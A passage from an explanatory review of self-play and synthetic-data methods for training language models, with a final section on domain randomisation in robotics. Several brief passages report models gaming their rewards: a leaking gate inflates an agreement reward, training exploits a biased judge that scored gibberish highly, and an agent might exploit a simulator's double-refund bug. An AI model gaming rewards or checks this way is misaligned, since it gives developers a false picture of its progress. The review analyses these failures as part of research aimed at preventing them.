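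The twin task removes this ambiguity. Its programs are expressions built from 15 operations on two whole numbers, and each has exactly one answer. For example, with $x = 1$ and $y = -3$, `MAX(x, ABS(y))` gives 3. The two ungated runs that rewarded agreement still fell well below the starting accuracy, so the drift toward wrong answers does not depend on quirks of Python. The two that used the executor stayed near the starting accuracy. According to the paper's summary, no reward it tested was sufficient without the gate, but this is true for Python and not for the twin. The twin's test had only 150 questions, so the standard error is about four points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains to about 0.60 with the gate on are less certain.

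Among the ungated runs that rewarded agreement, the run whose proposer used the executor's outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts converge faster. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, where the gate admitted only clean programs and the solver did not collapse. They report no repeat runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

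### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate to admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer relied on its own claims. Admitting 5% of the failed programs widened the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's true accuracy on its training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when 20% of the failed programs were admitted, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

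A developer who tracked only a broader average of several tests would not have known that the model could no longer do the task it was practising. At a leak of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training. It fell below that starting value only at a leak of 70%.

The safe leak rate probably differs between proposers. The leak rate is the share of failed programs admitted, so the share of bad tasks in the training data also depends on how often proposals fail. At a 20% leak rate, about 17% of the admitted tasks are bad if half of all proposals fail, and 64% are bad if nine in ten fail.

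Theory for fixed sets of tasks predicts that noisy rewards reverse learning only when the checker is worse than chance. This loop collapsed at a much lower error rate. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since bad tasks also change which tasks the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose because the experiment tested errors in admitting tasks, not the errors in rewarding answers that the theory covers.

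In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Pu and colleagues conclude that loosening the gate doesn't help even a model that has stabilised. But a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. It is unclear why the same leak would do so much more damage later, though accuracy may just vary a lot from run to run.

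### When the proposer runs out of new tasks

The strict gate kept training stable, but the model eventually stopped improving. In the run that used the executor for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new tasks. It then improved more slowly by practising stored tasks, and stagnated after about step 440. In the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of proposals eventually entered the training data, or about one of the 128 proposed at each step.

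Pu and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the proposer's limited capacity to invent new problems. They also report that the main limit on the supply was the range of difficulty that suited the solver. They did not measure how similar the proposals were, so the proposer might have been repeating itself or writing varied tasks that were all too easy. Loosening the gate did not increase the supply until training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks but did not try it.

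In this experiment, an outside check kept the loop stable, rather than added variety. An entropy bonus could not have replaced that check. But the gate could not supply new tasks, and by the end there were very few to choose from.

### Repetition that a penalty can miss

An executor restricts self-play to tasks that a program can run. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the executor in *R-Zero* so that a model could also generate its own training data in other areas, although they acknowledged in their 2025 preprint that the quality of such data is hard to ensure. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts give that answer, and it is penalised for questions that share many word sequences with others in the same batch.

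Majority voting works well when mistakes are scattered. If 30% of attempts are right and the rest are spread over many different errors, the right answer still gets the most votes, but it loses if 40% of attempts share the same error. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers dropped from 79% to 63% during training, and that R-Zero's performance declined after three or four iterations.

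Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, identified repetition as another cause of the decline. The penalty fell during training, as if the questions were becoming more varied, but they increasingly repeated both earlier iterations and one another. Li and colleagues call this a "diversity illusion". One form arises because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so a proposer can return to a type of question that earned high rewards in an earlier iteration. The other arises because R-Zero compares wording. A question about chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs shares few words with one about 20 motorbikes and cars with 56 wheels, yet both lead to the same two equations.

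R-Diverse addresses the second problem by comparing how questions are solved. A separate language model translates each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar procedures get similar lists. The farm and car park questions should then be identified as near duplicates. The loop never uses these programs to check answers.

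For the first problem, R-Diverse remembers questions from earlier iterations. Let $s_{\max}$ be a new question's similarity to its closest match in memory and $s_{\text{mean}}$ its average similarity to everything there. The penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,s_{\max}-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,s_{\text{mean}}-0.25)$$

A question whose similarity to earlier questions is 0.9 for the closest match and 0.35 on average would lose 0.25, half the maximum reward for difficulty. The average matters because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to a heavily used topic. R-Diverse also fills 30% of the solver's training set with old questions to limit forgetting.

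On seven maths benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 42.6. R-Zero raised this to 49.1 after three iterations, but the score had fallen back to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse reached 50.7 after three iterations and 52.6 after five. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero peaked at 54.7 and R-Diverse ended at 56.5. After three iterations, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points on the smaller model and 0.7 on the larger one, so its main advantage was that it kept improving after that.

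Removing the memory, including the old questions, lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. The proposer also stayed close to its target difficulty, since the solver that each batch was written for got between 47% and 51% of the questions right. R-Diverse still treats the majority answer as correct, so a wider range of questions helped here without any outside check on the answers.

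The supply of new questions remained limited, however. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each question with the closest earlier ones, it classified 53% of R-Diverse's questions as repeats in the last iteration, down from 59%. For R-Zero, the share rose from 71% to 84%.

### Tasks drawn from documents

Another way to get new questions is to give the proposer outside text. In SPICE, the proposer receives a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage, so the two roles have different information even though they share the same weights.

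Liu and colleagues give an example based on a passage about the solar system. Early in training, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later it described an alien planet with its own perfect eclipses and asked how far away the planet's star must be. The proposer's reward depends on the share $p$ of attempts that succeed:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p)-0.25\right)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

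This equals 1 when half of the attempts succeed, about 0.28 when a tenth do, and 0.04 when all or none do.

The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths and general reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. In the "stronger proposer" column, a fixed model with 32 billion weights wrote the questions.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Stronger proposer | SPICE |
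|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the best average for every model. On OctoThinker-8B, though, its score matches the best competing score to one decimal place on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, including some very large ones. This coincidence is odd enough to warrant an independent replication.

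In the most relevant test, which removed the documents, Qwen3-4B scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 when they were included. Self-play without documents gained 4.9 points over the untrained model, and adding documents gained another 3.2. The documents supplied both new subject matter and answers that did not come from the solver's own votes, so this test doesn't show which of the two helped.

Documents alone were also not enough. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but used Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer, which keeps rising as the solver fails more often, the average was again only 40.7. The choice of documents also mattered, since training on maths documents alone gave the best maths scores and the worst general ones, while general documents had the opposite effect.

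*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use a search tool. Its proposer writes questions that the solver must search to answer, and training uses no curated set of questions and answers. The paper reports that these agents match or exceed strong agents trained on such sets.

### A small share of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving Large Language Models with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human-labelled examples to the R-Zero design. R-Few gives the proposer zero to five of these examples before it writes each question, and trains the solver on both the examples and the generated questions. It also restricts training to questions of medium difficulty.

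The "few" examples in R-Few number about 2,300 or 11,600, which is 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1 on nine benchmarks with the smaller set and 56.7 with the larger one, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. For Qwen3-4B, R-Few's best average was 50.7, clearly behind the 54.3 from training on the whole collection.

The paper includes no test of R-Few without the human examples. R-Zero is the closest comparison, because R-Few's proposer works the same way when given no examples, but R-Few adds a warm-up stage and a difficulty filter. On maths, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.0 with R-Few and 67.6 with R-Zero. Without the difficulty filter, R-Few scored 69.1. That leaves a modest benefit of about 1.5 points for the human examples and the warm-up together.

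The effect on variety looks larger. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions kept a stable length and variety. In a separate test, examples from a given subject usually improved performance in that subject most, so a developer can use them to influence which subjects a loop improves in, as well as to increase variety.

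### No human tasks, but an executor

*Absolute Zero* (2025) comes closest of these systems to a loop without outside data. The model writes its own starting tasks and then proposes three kinds of problem about Python programs: predicting an output, finding an input that produces a given output, and working out a program from examples of its behaviour. It sees some stored tasks each time it proposes a new one. Before a task is stored, a code executor confirms that the program runs, is safe and gives the same output each time.

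The developer supplies no tasks, but the loop isn't closed, because the rules of Python determine the answers. The model had also learned from a lot of human writing before self-play began. In the SPICE team's comparison, Absolute Zero did slightly better than R-Zero on three of the four base models and slightly worse on the fourth. An executor seems to give only a small advantage on tests like these, which mostly measure maths and general reasoning rather than the coding tasks it can check. Absolute Zero did worse than SPICE on all four models, though the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using documents and how much from practising a wider range of subjects.

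### Tasks that no program can check

Chen and colleagues report that self-training tends to degrade where answers can't be checked, but researchers are trying to extend self-play to such tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) covers open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) has a judge that evolves along with the proposer and solver. Such a judge may be less of an outside check than a fixed one.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, argue that such tasks are harder to keep varied. The proposer tends to write clean, familiar ones and neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors. R-Diverse's measure of skills helps little here because it requires turning each question into a program, and Li and colleagues accept that it may not work for tasks that are hard to formalise.

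Outside examples can widen the range of tasks here too. Yu, Mou and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated the effective number of distinct kinds, a measure similar to the joke-teller's effective number of jokes. Without examples, the best two models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, scored 12.0 and 11.1. Prompting that drew on a whole set of 175 existing instructions scored 29.1, above the set's own 20.0. The models wrote only one round of requests and no model was trained afterwards, so the result doesn't show that the variety would last or that the requests would teach a model anything.

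Judging the answers is harder, because SPICE's method requires a reference answer that a simple program can compare with the solver's. A document can suggest a topic for a short story, but a story has no such answer. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested possible judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), GPT-5.1 chose correctly 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%. With rubrics, both reached 75%, and the best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 84%.

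Even 84% may be less safe than it sounds. Pu and colleagues' gate admitted bad tasks at random, so the proposer could not learn which would get through. But a judge biased towards long answers makes the same mistake every time, so training can exploit it, as happened when Karpathy's judge gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh". Yu, Mou and colleagues propose classifiers that detect such tricks and a reward for requests unlike earlier ones, but they have not tested either in a self-play loop.

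## Generating varied synthetic text

Most synthetic training data comes from a simpler process than self-play. A developer asks a model for thousands of texts, discards some and trains another model, the student, on the rest. No solver's results guide the next request, so much of the variety has to come from the requests themselves. Counting different requests is easy, but the developer usually has to train a student to find out whether it learns different things from the resulting texts.

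### From seeds to training data

The developer chooses seeds, such as documents, topics, random words or personas (short descriptions of imaginary people). A program inserts one or more seeds into each prompt, and the generator writes a text. If a suitable check exists, a verifier rejects texts that fail it, and a filter removes near-duplicates. The developer then mixes the remaining texts with real data and trains the student on the mixture. For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT models, the seeds were randomly sampled keywords that each story had to contain.

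Seeds bring in outside variety if they come from people or real documents, but a list of topics written by the generator may be as narrow as its other output. The person who writes the prompt templates adds some variety by choosing what kinds of text to request. Real data adds more, though it is hard to determine what share a loop needs. The verifier and the duplicate filter can only remove texts, so they add no variety.

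Asking the same question ten times uses none of these outside sources. The joke-teller that repeats one joke 97% of the time produces an average of about 1.3 different jokes in ten attempts and 2.9 in a hundred. Similarly, according to *PRISM* (2026), repeated samples from a reasoning model after post-training revisit the same lines of reasoning, which makes rare but better solutions harder to find. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites evidence that different models also give similar answers to the same prompt.

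Let $S$ be the seed and $Y$ the resulting text. The entropy of the texts has two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid S) + I(S;Y)$$

The first part is the variety the generator produces when the seed stays the same. The second, the mutual information between seed and text, is the variety that comes from changing the seed. It is zero if the developer always uses the same seed, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the seeds.

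### A thousand prompts and thirty lessons

Suppose a developer wants maths problems and has 20 topics, 10 personas and 5 types of task. The developer might request a word problem about mixtures set in a nurse's working day, or a worked solution with a mistake to find, set in a café. Combining one item from each list gives $20 \times 10 \times 5 = 1{,}000$ distinct prompts, or about 10 bits of entropy if the developer uses each equally often.

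Much of this variety may not affect what the student learns. The nurse dilutes a saline solution and the barista blends two coffees, but both problems use the same equation. If a persona changes only the setting, the 1,000 prompts contain 100 combinations of topic and task. If the generator also uses only six techniques to cover the 20 topics, at most 30 distinct lessons remain, or about 4.9 bits, and each lesson appears around 33 times.

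Some repetition is useful, since a student model may need examples of a technique in several settings before it can recognise that technique in a new one. But adding another 90 personas would produce 10,000 prompts and still only 30 lessons. A filter that compares wording would miss most of this repetition, as R-Zero's penalty did.

### Embeddings, skills and gradients

To count the different things a dataset teaches rather than the prompts it contains, a developer needs a measure of how similar two examples are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To measure variety in skills, the developer can have a language model name the kinds of reasoning each problem requires, then calculate the entropy of those labels. A third measure compares gradients, the directions in which training on each example would move a model's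 weights.

Gradients have the most direct connection to learning. If a model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, its loss $\ell$ on a test question $z'$ falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

Two examples whose gradients point in the same direction therefore help with the same test questions, even if one is about saline and the other about coffee.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, turned this into a measure called G-Vendi. They calculate each example's gradient in a small model with half a billion weights, compress it to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a length of 1. They then make a table of the similarities between all pairs of examples and divide it by the number of examples. The table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is

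$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

This is an effective number of examples, like the joke-teller's effective number of jokes. For two examples with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the nurse's and barista's problems had a similarity of 0.2 by embeddings and 0.9 by gradients, the formula would give an effective number of 1.96 by embeddings but only 1.22 by gradients.

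To compare the measures, Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions. They drew many subsets of the same size but different diversity, and trained a copy of a student model with 1 billion weights on each. For subsets of 100,000 problems, they compared each measure's ranking of the subsets with the students' ranking on seven benchmarks unlike the generator's starting examples. The correlation was 0.90 for gradients, 0.81 for skills, 0.75 for embeddings and 0.74 for the variety of word pairs. The measures that need less compute are therefore informative when nobody is trying to increase them.

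They can mislead when a developer increases the wrong kind of diversity. Jung's team had the 72-billion-parameter model write two more collections of 100,000 problems, one using 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, the other using 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. Both allow a million pairings of an example with a persona. The table gives scores for students trained on parts of each collection, scaled so that a model trained on the full 1.5 million problems scores 100.

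| Training set | Student's score | Gradient diversity | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 problems, many examples | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| 10,000 problems, many personas | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| 50,000 problems, many examples | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| 50,000 problems, many personas | 42.1 | 88 | 31.2 |

The persona-heavy data looked more diverse when measured by embeddings, clearly so at 10,000 problems, but the students learned less from it. Even 50,000 of its problems gave worse results than 10,000 from the other collection. A limit of one hundred example problems is extreme, so the experiment doesn't show that personas do harm when a developer also has plenty of examples.

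In a separate comparison, prompts with personas gave better results than the alternatives for datasets below about 5,000 problems, but the advantage then disappeared. By 50,000 to 100,000 problems, performance had plateaued at about the same level as prompting with a few examples and no persona. This fits the idea that personas help a generator reach its existing range of lessons sooner but don't extend that range.

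The measure needs a separate check on quality, because a wrong answer or a page of random letters would also produce an unusual gradient. It also depends on which small model supplies the gradients. With subsets of 10,000 problems, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.77 when the team used a version of that model without instruction tuning.

### Filling the gaps in a dataset

A developer can use gradients to choose new examples as well as to measure old ones. Prismatic Synthesis groups the existing problems into clusters with similar gradients. It then prompts a generator with five random examples from the dataset, and keeps a new problem only if it falls into one of the smaller clusters. With 100,000 maths problems, it would form 1,000 clusters and keep only new problems that fall into the 500 smallest. It repeats these steps as the dataset grows.

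The team expanded 94,000 maths problems into a million in this way. The 72-billion-parameter model wrote the problems, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solved each one three times. A problem passed if at least two of the three answers agreed, so an error the solver made repeatedly could still get through.

Training on this data raised the average score of a student model with 7 billion weights from 54.1 to 75.3 across seven maths benchmarks. A version of the same base model trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 72.8. Jung and colleagues' student beat the R1-trained version on six of the seven. Their claim of state-of-the-art results on six benchmarks is too strong, because their student ranked first on only four in their own comparison.

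Most of the 21-point gain probably comes from distillation, in which a student learns from a stronger model's output. The 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions was itself distilled from R1. Better evidence for diversification is that Prismatic Synthesis kept improving the student beyond about 100,000 problems, by which point ordinary prompting and personas had stopped helping.

### Asking for several answers at once

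Changing the form of a request can also increase variety, without any new seeds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask a model for several answers, usually five, and for the probability of each. They blame narrow output partly on the people who rate answers for training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ combines its real quality with a bonus for being likely under the base model:

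$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If training uses a reference penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result is

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a base model tells one joke 40% of the time and three others 20% each, the model would tell the first joke 97% of the time after training. These numbers are only illustrative, because the estimate of $\alpha$ used average probabilities per token, while the example uses the probabilities of whole jokes.

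Raters' preferences can't explain all of the narrowing. In the team's tests on poems, a base model with 70 billion weights scored 45% for diversity. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 21% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 11% after training on preferences. The larger loss came before the preference stage, as it did in Olmo 3. Verbalized sampling kept the score at about 30% after both stages, so a different prompt could recover much of the lost variety.

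Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety makes better training data. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each set of 1,000 competition maths questions, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. They then fine-tuned three student models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on each set. The table gives the students' average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| How the generator wrote the questions | Average accuracy |
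|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One per prompt | 30.6% |
| One per prompt, after reasoning step by step | 33.7% |
| One per turn of a conversation | 33.2% |
| Five at once | 34.3% |
| Five at once, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 36.9% |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions generated one per prompt made the students worse on average. The 4-billion-parameter student's score fell from 40.7% to 34.5% when it trained on these questions from GPT-4.1, but rose to 45.9% with the best set from the same generator. Both sets contained 1,000 questions, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. With so few questions, though, another sample might rank the closest methods differently.

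The basic form of verbalized sampling scored 5.5 points higher than asking for one question per prompt. Asking for five questions at once provided 3.7 of those points, since the model can see the questions it has already written and avoid repeating them. Asking for probabilities added the other 1.8 points, but this benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. The test measured coverage and did not involve training a student.

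### A book as a set of prompts

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that language models had no equivalent of the way people think through a book. About a year earlier, *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) had introduced EntiGraph, a method that does part of this. EntiGraph varies its requests instead of asking for the same reflection ten times. A language model lists a document's entities, such as its people, places and concepts, then writes about how two or three of them relate in that document. A chapter with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so it provides 4,495 different requests.

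The team started with 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned these into 455 million tokens of notes, about 350 for every original token. The team then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on the notes and some general text. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without showing it the documents.

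Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Each tenfold increase in synthetic text added about the same number of points, and the trend had not levelled off by 455 million tokens. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. For a collection this small, a search system that gave relevant passages to the model without the extra training did better than EntiGraph, at 60.4%. Using both raised accuracy to 62.6%.

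The team also had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the documents repeatedly with three fixed prompts, but accuracy improved far more slowly than it did with EntiGraph. The gap was clear by 38 million tokens, where they stopped, so they didn't test whether paraphrases would eventually catch up.

The paraphrases didn't look repetitive by the usual standards. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, his dissertation on this and related work, compared both kinds of text with the originals. Only 3.0% of four-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the source, compared with 3.7% for EntiGraph. New wording was therefore not enough to make the paraphrases as useful. (The comparison did not measure how much the synthetic texts resembled one another.)

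The 2024 paper explains the benefit with a simple model of a document as a network of $V$ entities, where the text states relations from each entity to $\lambda$ others on average. Ordinary training memorises only the stated relations. EntiGraph picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated relations from one to the other. If the text connects A to B and B to C, the notes can connect A to C, but they add nothing when there is no chain.

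When $V$ is very large and $\lambda$ is above 1, the share of all pairs that such chains can eventually connect is

$$(1-\rho)^2, \quad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)}$$

and $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With two stated relations per entity, $\rho$ is about 0.20 and the share is about 64%. With 1,000 entities, the text would state only about 0.2% of the possible relations, so most of what a reader could work out is never written down. But no amount of rewriting can supply the other 36%. This agrees with the data processing inequality, because the notes make the document's information easier to learn without adding to it.

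The theory predicts that accuracy grows quickly at first, then with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off. Yang reports a close fit to the measured curve, but this is fairly weak support for the theory, because the formula sums many exponential curves with different rates and could fit many smooth trends.

EntiGraph supports Karpathy's suggestion that a model should treat a book as a set of prompts. It is also consistent with his complaint about repeated reflections, since systematically varying the question avoids much of that repetition. Karpathy also wanted the model to reconcile the book with what it already knew, but each EntiGraph note only discusses entities from a single document. The method does not settle whether a model will get worse if it keeps training on its own reflections, as he predicted.

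### Rephrasing web pages

Paraphrasing seems more useful when there are many documents to paraphrase. Yang's dissertation cites work by Pratyush Maini and colleagues in which rephrased documents made pretraining more efficient. It also cites a 2025 study by the company DatologyAI in which synthetic data was up to seven times as effective as real data. But Oded Ovadia and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they continued a model's pretraining on paraphrases of Wikipedia articles.

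The number of seeds may explain part of the difference. In a large web collection, nearly every prompt contains a different page, so the paraphrasing model only needs to preserve variety that people already supplied. With 265 documents, it has to rewrite each one many times. Yang also cites evidence that a student trained on a teacher's synthetic text soon approaches the teacher's performance and then gains little from more of that text.

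### Distillation and self-improvement

Most of these gains came from generators stronger than the models being trained. Jung's and Zhang's teams trained student models with at most 8 billion parameters on the output of models with 32 billion or more, or of large commercial models. In the main EntiGraph experiment, GPT-4 Turbo taught a model with 8 billion parameters. Haoyan Yang and colleagues define self-improvement in a way that allows such teachers. Zitong Yang's EntiGraph dissertation excludes them from its pretraining experiments because learning from a more capable teacher would make improvement trivially easy.

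He also repeated the EntiGraph experiment with a generator about as capable as the student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo's notes, but adding more text raised it at the same rate. After 334 million tokens, the student beat the 51.3% that GPT-4 Turbo had scored without the documents. EntiGraph also beat paraphrases by the same smaller generator. A strong teacher therefore improved the notes, but writing about relations helped even without one. This is close to self-improvement, although the generator had received instruction training that the student had not.

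Yang's Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining uses no teacher model. A model learns from the pretraining collection how to write a new document based on an existing one, such as a programming tutorial based on a research paper. A model then trains on the new documents together with the originals. The human-written collection still supplies all the facts. With equal computing time, this method closed up to 60% of the performance gap between repeating the original data and having unlimited new real data.

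A good result after one round of distillation is weak evidence that the data could sustain a loop. Yang's dissertation also describes s1K, a set of 1,000 questions chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity, with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on s1K raised its accuracy on a 2024 maths competition from 26.7% to 50.0%, even though about half of the answers in the set are wrong. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial additional gain. Yang concludes that the model learned patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. The wrong answers might matter much more if the fine-tuned model wrote the next training set.

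The training experiments with EntiGraph, Prismatic Synthesis and verbalized sampling each ran for only one round, so the student never generated new data for its own training. Prismatic Synthesis repeats its selection step, but uses the same generator throughout. A one-round experiment can miss later losses, such as when a small model trained through self-play with R-Zero lost nearly all of its early gains.

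A second round of EntiGraph would also have to deal with errors in the notes. In a sample of 150 sentences, the team judged 53% to be subjective and found that the source supported about 94% of the rest. If each new model wrote its notes from the previous notes alone, with the same accuracy and no corrections, only about 75% of the factual claims would still be supported after five rounds, and 56% after ten. But EntiGraph's prompts include the original document, so each round could work from that instead.

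## Simulated situations for training agents

An agent needs practice material that responds to its actions, whereas a synthetic maths problem is fixed once written. A scenario therefore has a starting state, possible actions, rules for what each action does, and usually a test of success. In a simulated online shop, the starting state might include a customer with a broken mug, and the test might be whether the right refund reached the right account. Yang and colleagues describe data from such practice as "earned" through trial and error, unlike text that a model writes from its own weights.

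Errors also do more damage in a scenario than in a set of maths problems, where a wrong answer affects only one example. If a simulated shop's software pays the same refund twice, every scenario with a refund has the flaw, and reinforcement learning may favour attempts that exploit it. Small errors accumulate over an episode too. A simulator that gets 98% of steps right will get a whole ten-step episode right about 82% of the time, and a 50-step episode only 36%.

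*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules. By this definition, a thousand refund requests in one shop are separate tasks in a single environment. An agent that has mastered them may know little about the rules of any other shop.

### Domain randomisation in robotics

Roboticists rely on simulators because practice on real robots is slow and can be dangerous. But a simulator's friction, weights and lighting never quite match reality, and a robot trained in a single version of the simulator may depend on that version's errors. Domain randomisation varies these settings throughout training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variation, the real world would look like "just another variation".

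In one experiment, researchers trained networks to locate objects on a table using only crude computer-generated images. They varied the lights, camera position, clutter and textures, without trying to make the textures realistic. In real photographs, the networks were wrong by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

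Tobin and colleagues found that variety mattered even when the amount of data stayed the same. With 10,000 training images, accuracy became much worse if the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Some kinds of variety mattered more than others. Leaving objects other than the target out of the training images raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

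Their experiments varied appearances but not physics. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) shows why varying physics matters. In one simulated test, a policy (the network that controls the robot) trained and tested without randomisation survived 95% of runs, while one trained and tested with randomisation survived 91%. On the physical bicycle, policies trained without randomisation vibrated strongly and fell at once, a failure that was not evident from the simulated scores.

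### How far to randomise

A simple calculation shows the cost of too much variation. Suppose a robot should reach a speed of 1 and has to choose how hard to push, $u$. Its speed is $ux$, where $x$ depends on its weight, motors and the floor. The simulator varies $x$ around an average of 1 with variance $s^2$. If the robot cannot tell which value of $x$ applies, its expected squared error is

$$(u-1)^2 + s^2u^2$$

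The best choice is $u = 1/(1+s^2)$. The second term penalises strong responses, much as Bishop's noise penalises steep curves. If $x$ is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, the robot pushes at 96% of the strength that suits an average robot. If $x$ is 0.4 or 1.6 with equal probability, it pushes at 74%. The wider range limits overshooting on an unusually responsive robot but makes an ordinary one too slow.

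*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of the same conservative behaviour. It recommends measuring the real robot as accurately as practical and then randomising what remains uncertain.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three ranges of variation for a 1.8-metre, 100 kg walking robot. The narrow range changed the weights of the robot's parts by up to 20% and the wide range by up to 60%, and the ranges differed similarly in friction, motor strength and delays. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.201 with the middle range and 0.265 with the wide range. The robot controlled its sideways speed and turning about equally well with all three. The team had selected the middle range for its main experiments,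 so that range may have received more tuning.

Experiments with other machines also fail to show that wider variation in training is always better. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. After training on 300 demonstrations, a control model called Pi 0.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts if object positions had been fixed, and in three of ten if they had varied within 10 cm. Success reached five in ten with a 20 cm range and fell to four in ten at 30 cm, despite more than twice as much data. With ten attempts per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that ranges wide enough to overlap with the test conditions did not consistently beat narrower ones. On one task, a narrow range did well even though the test conditions lay outside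 it.

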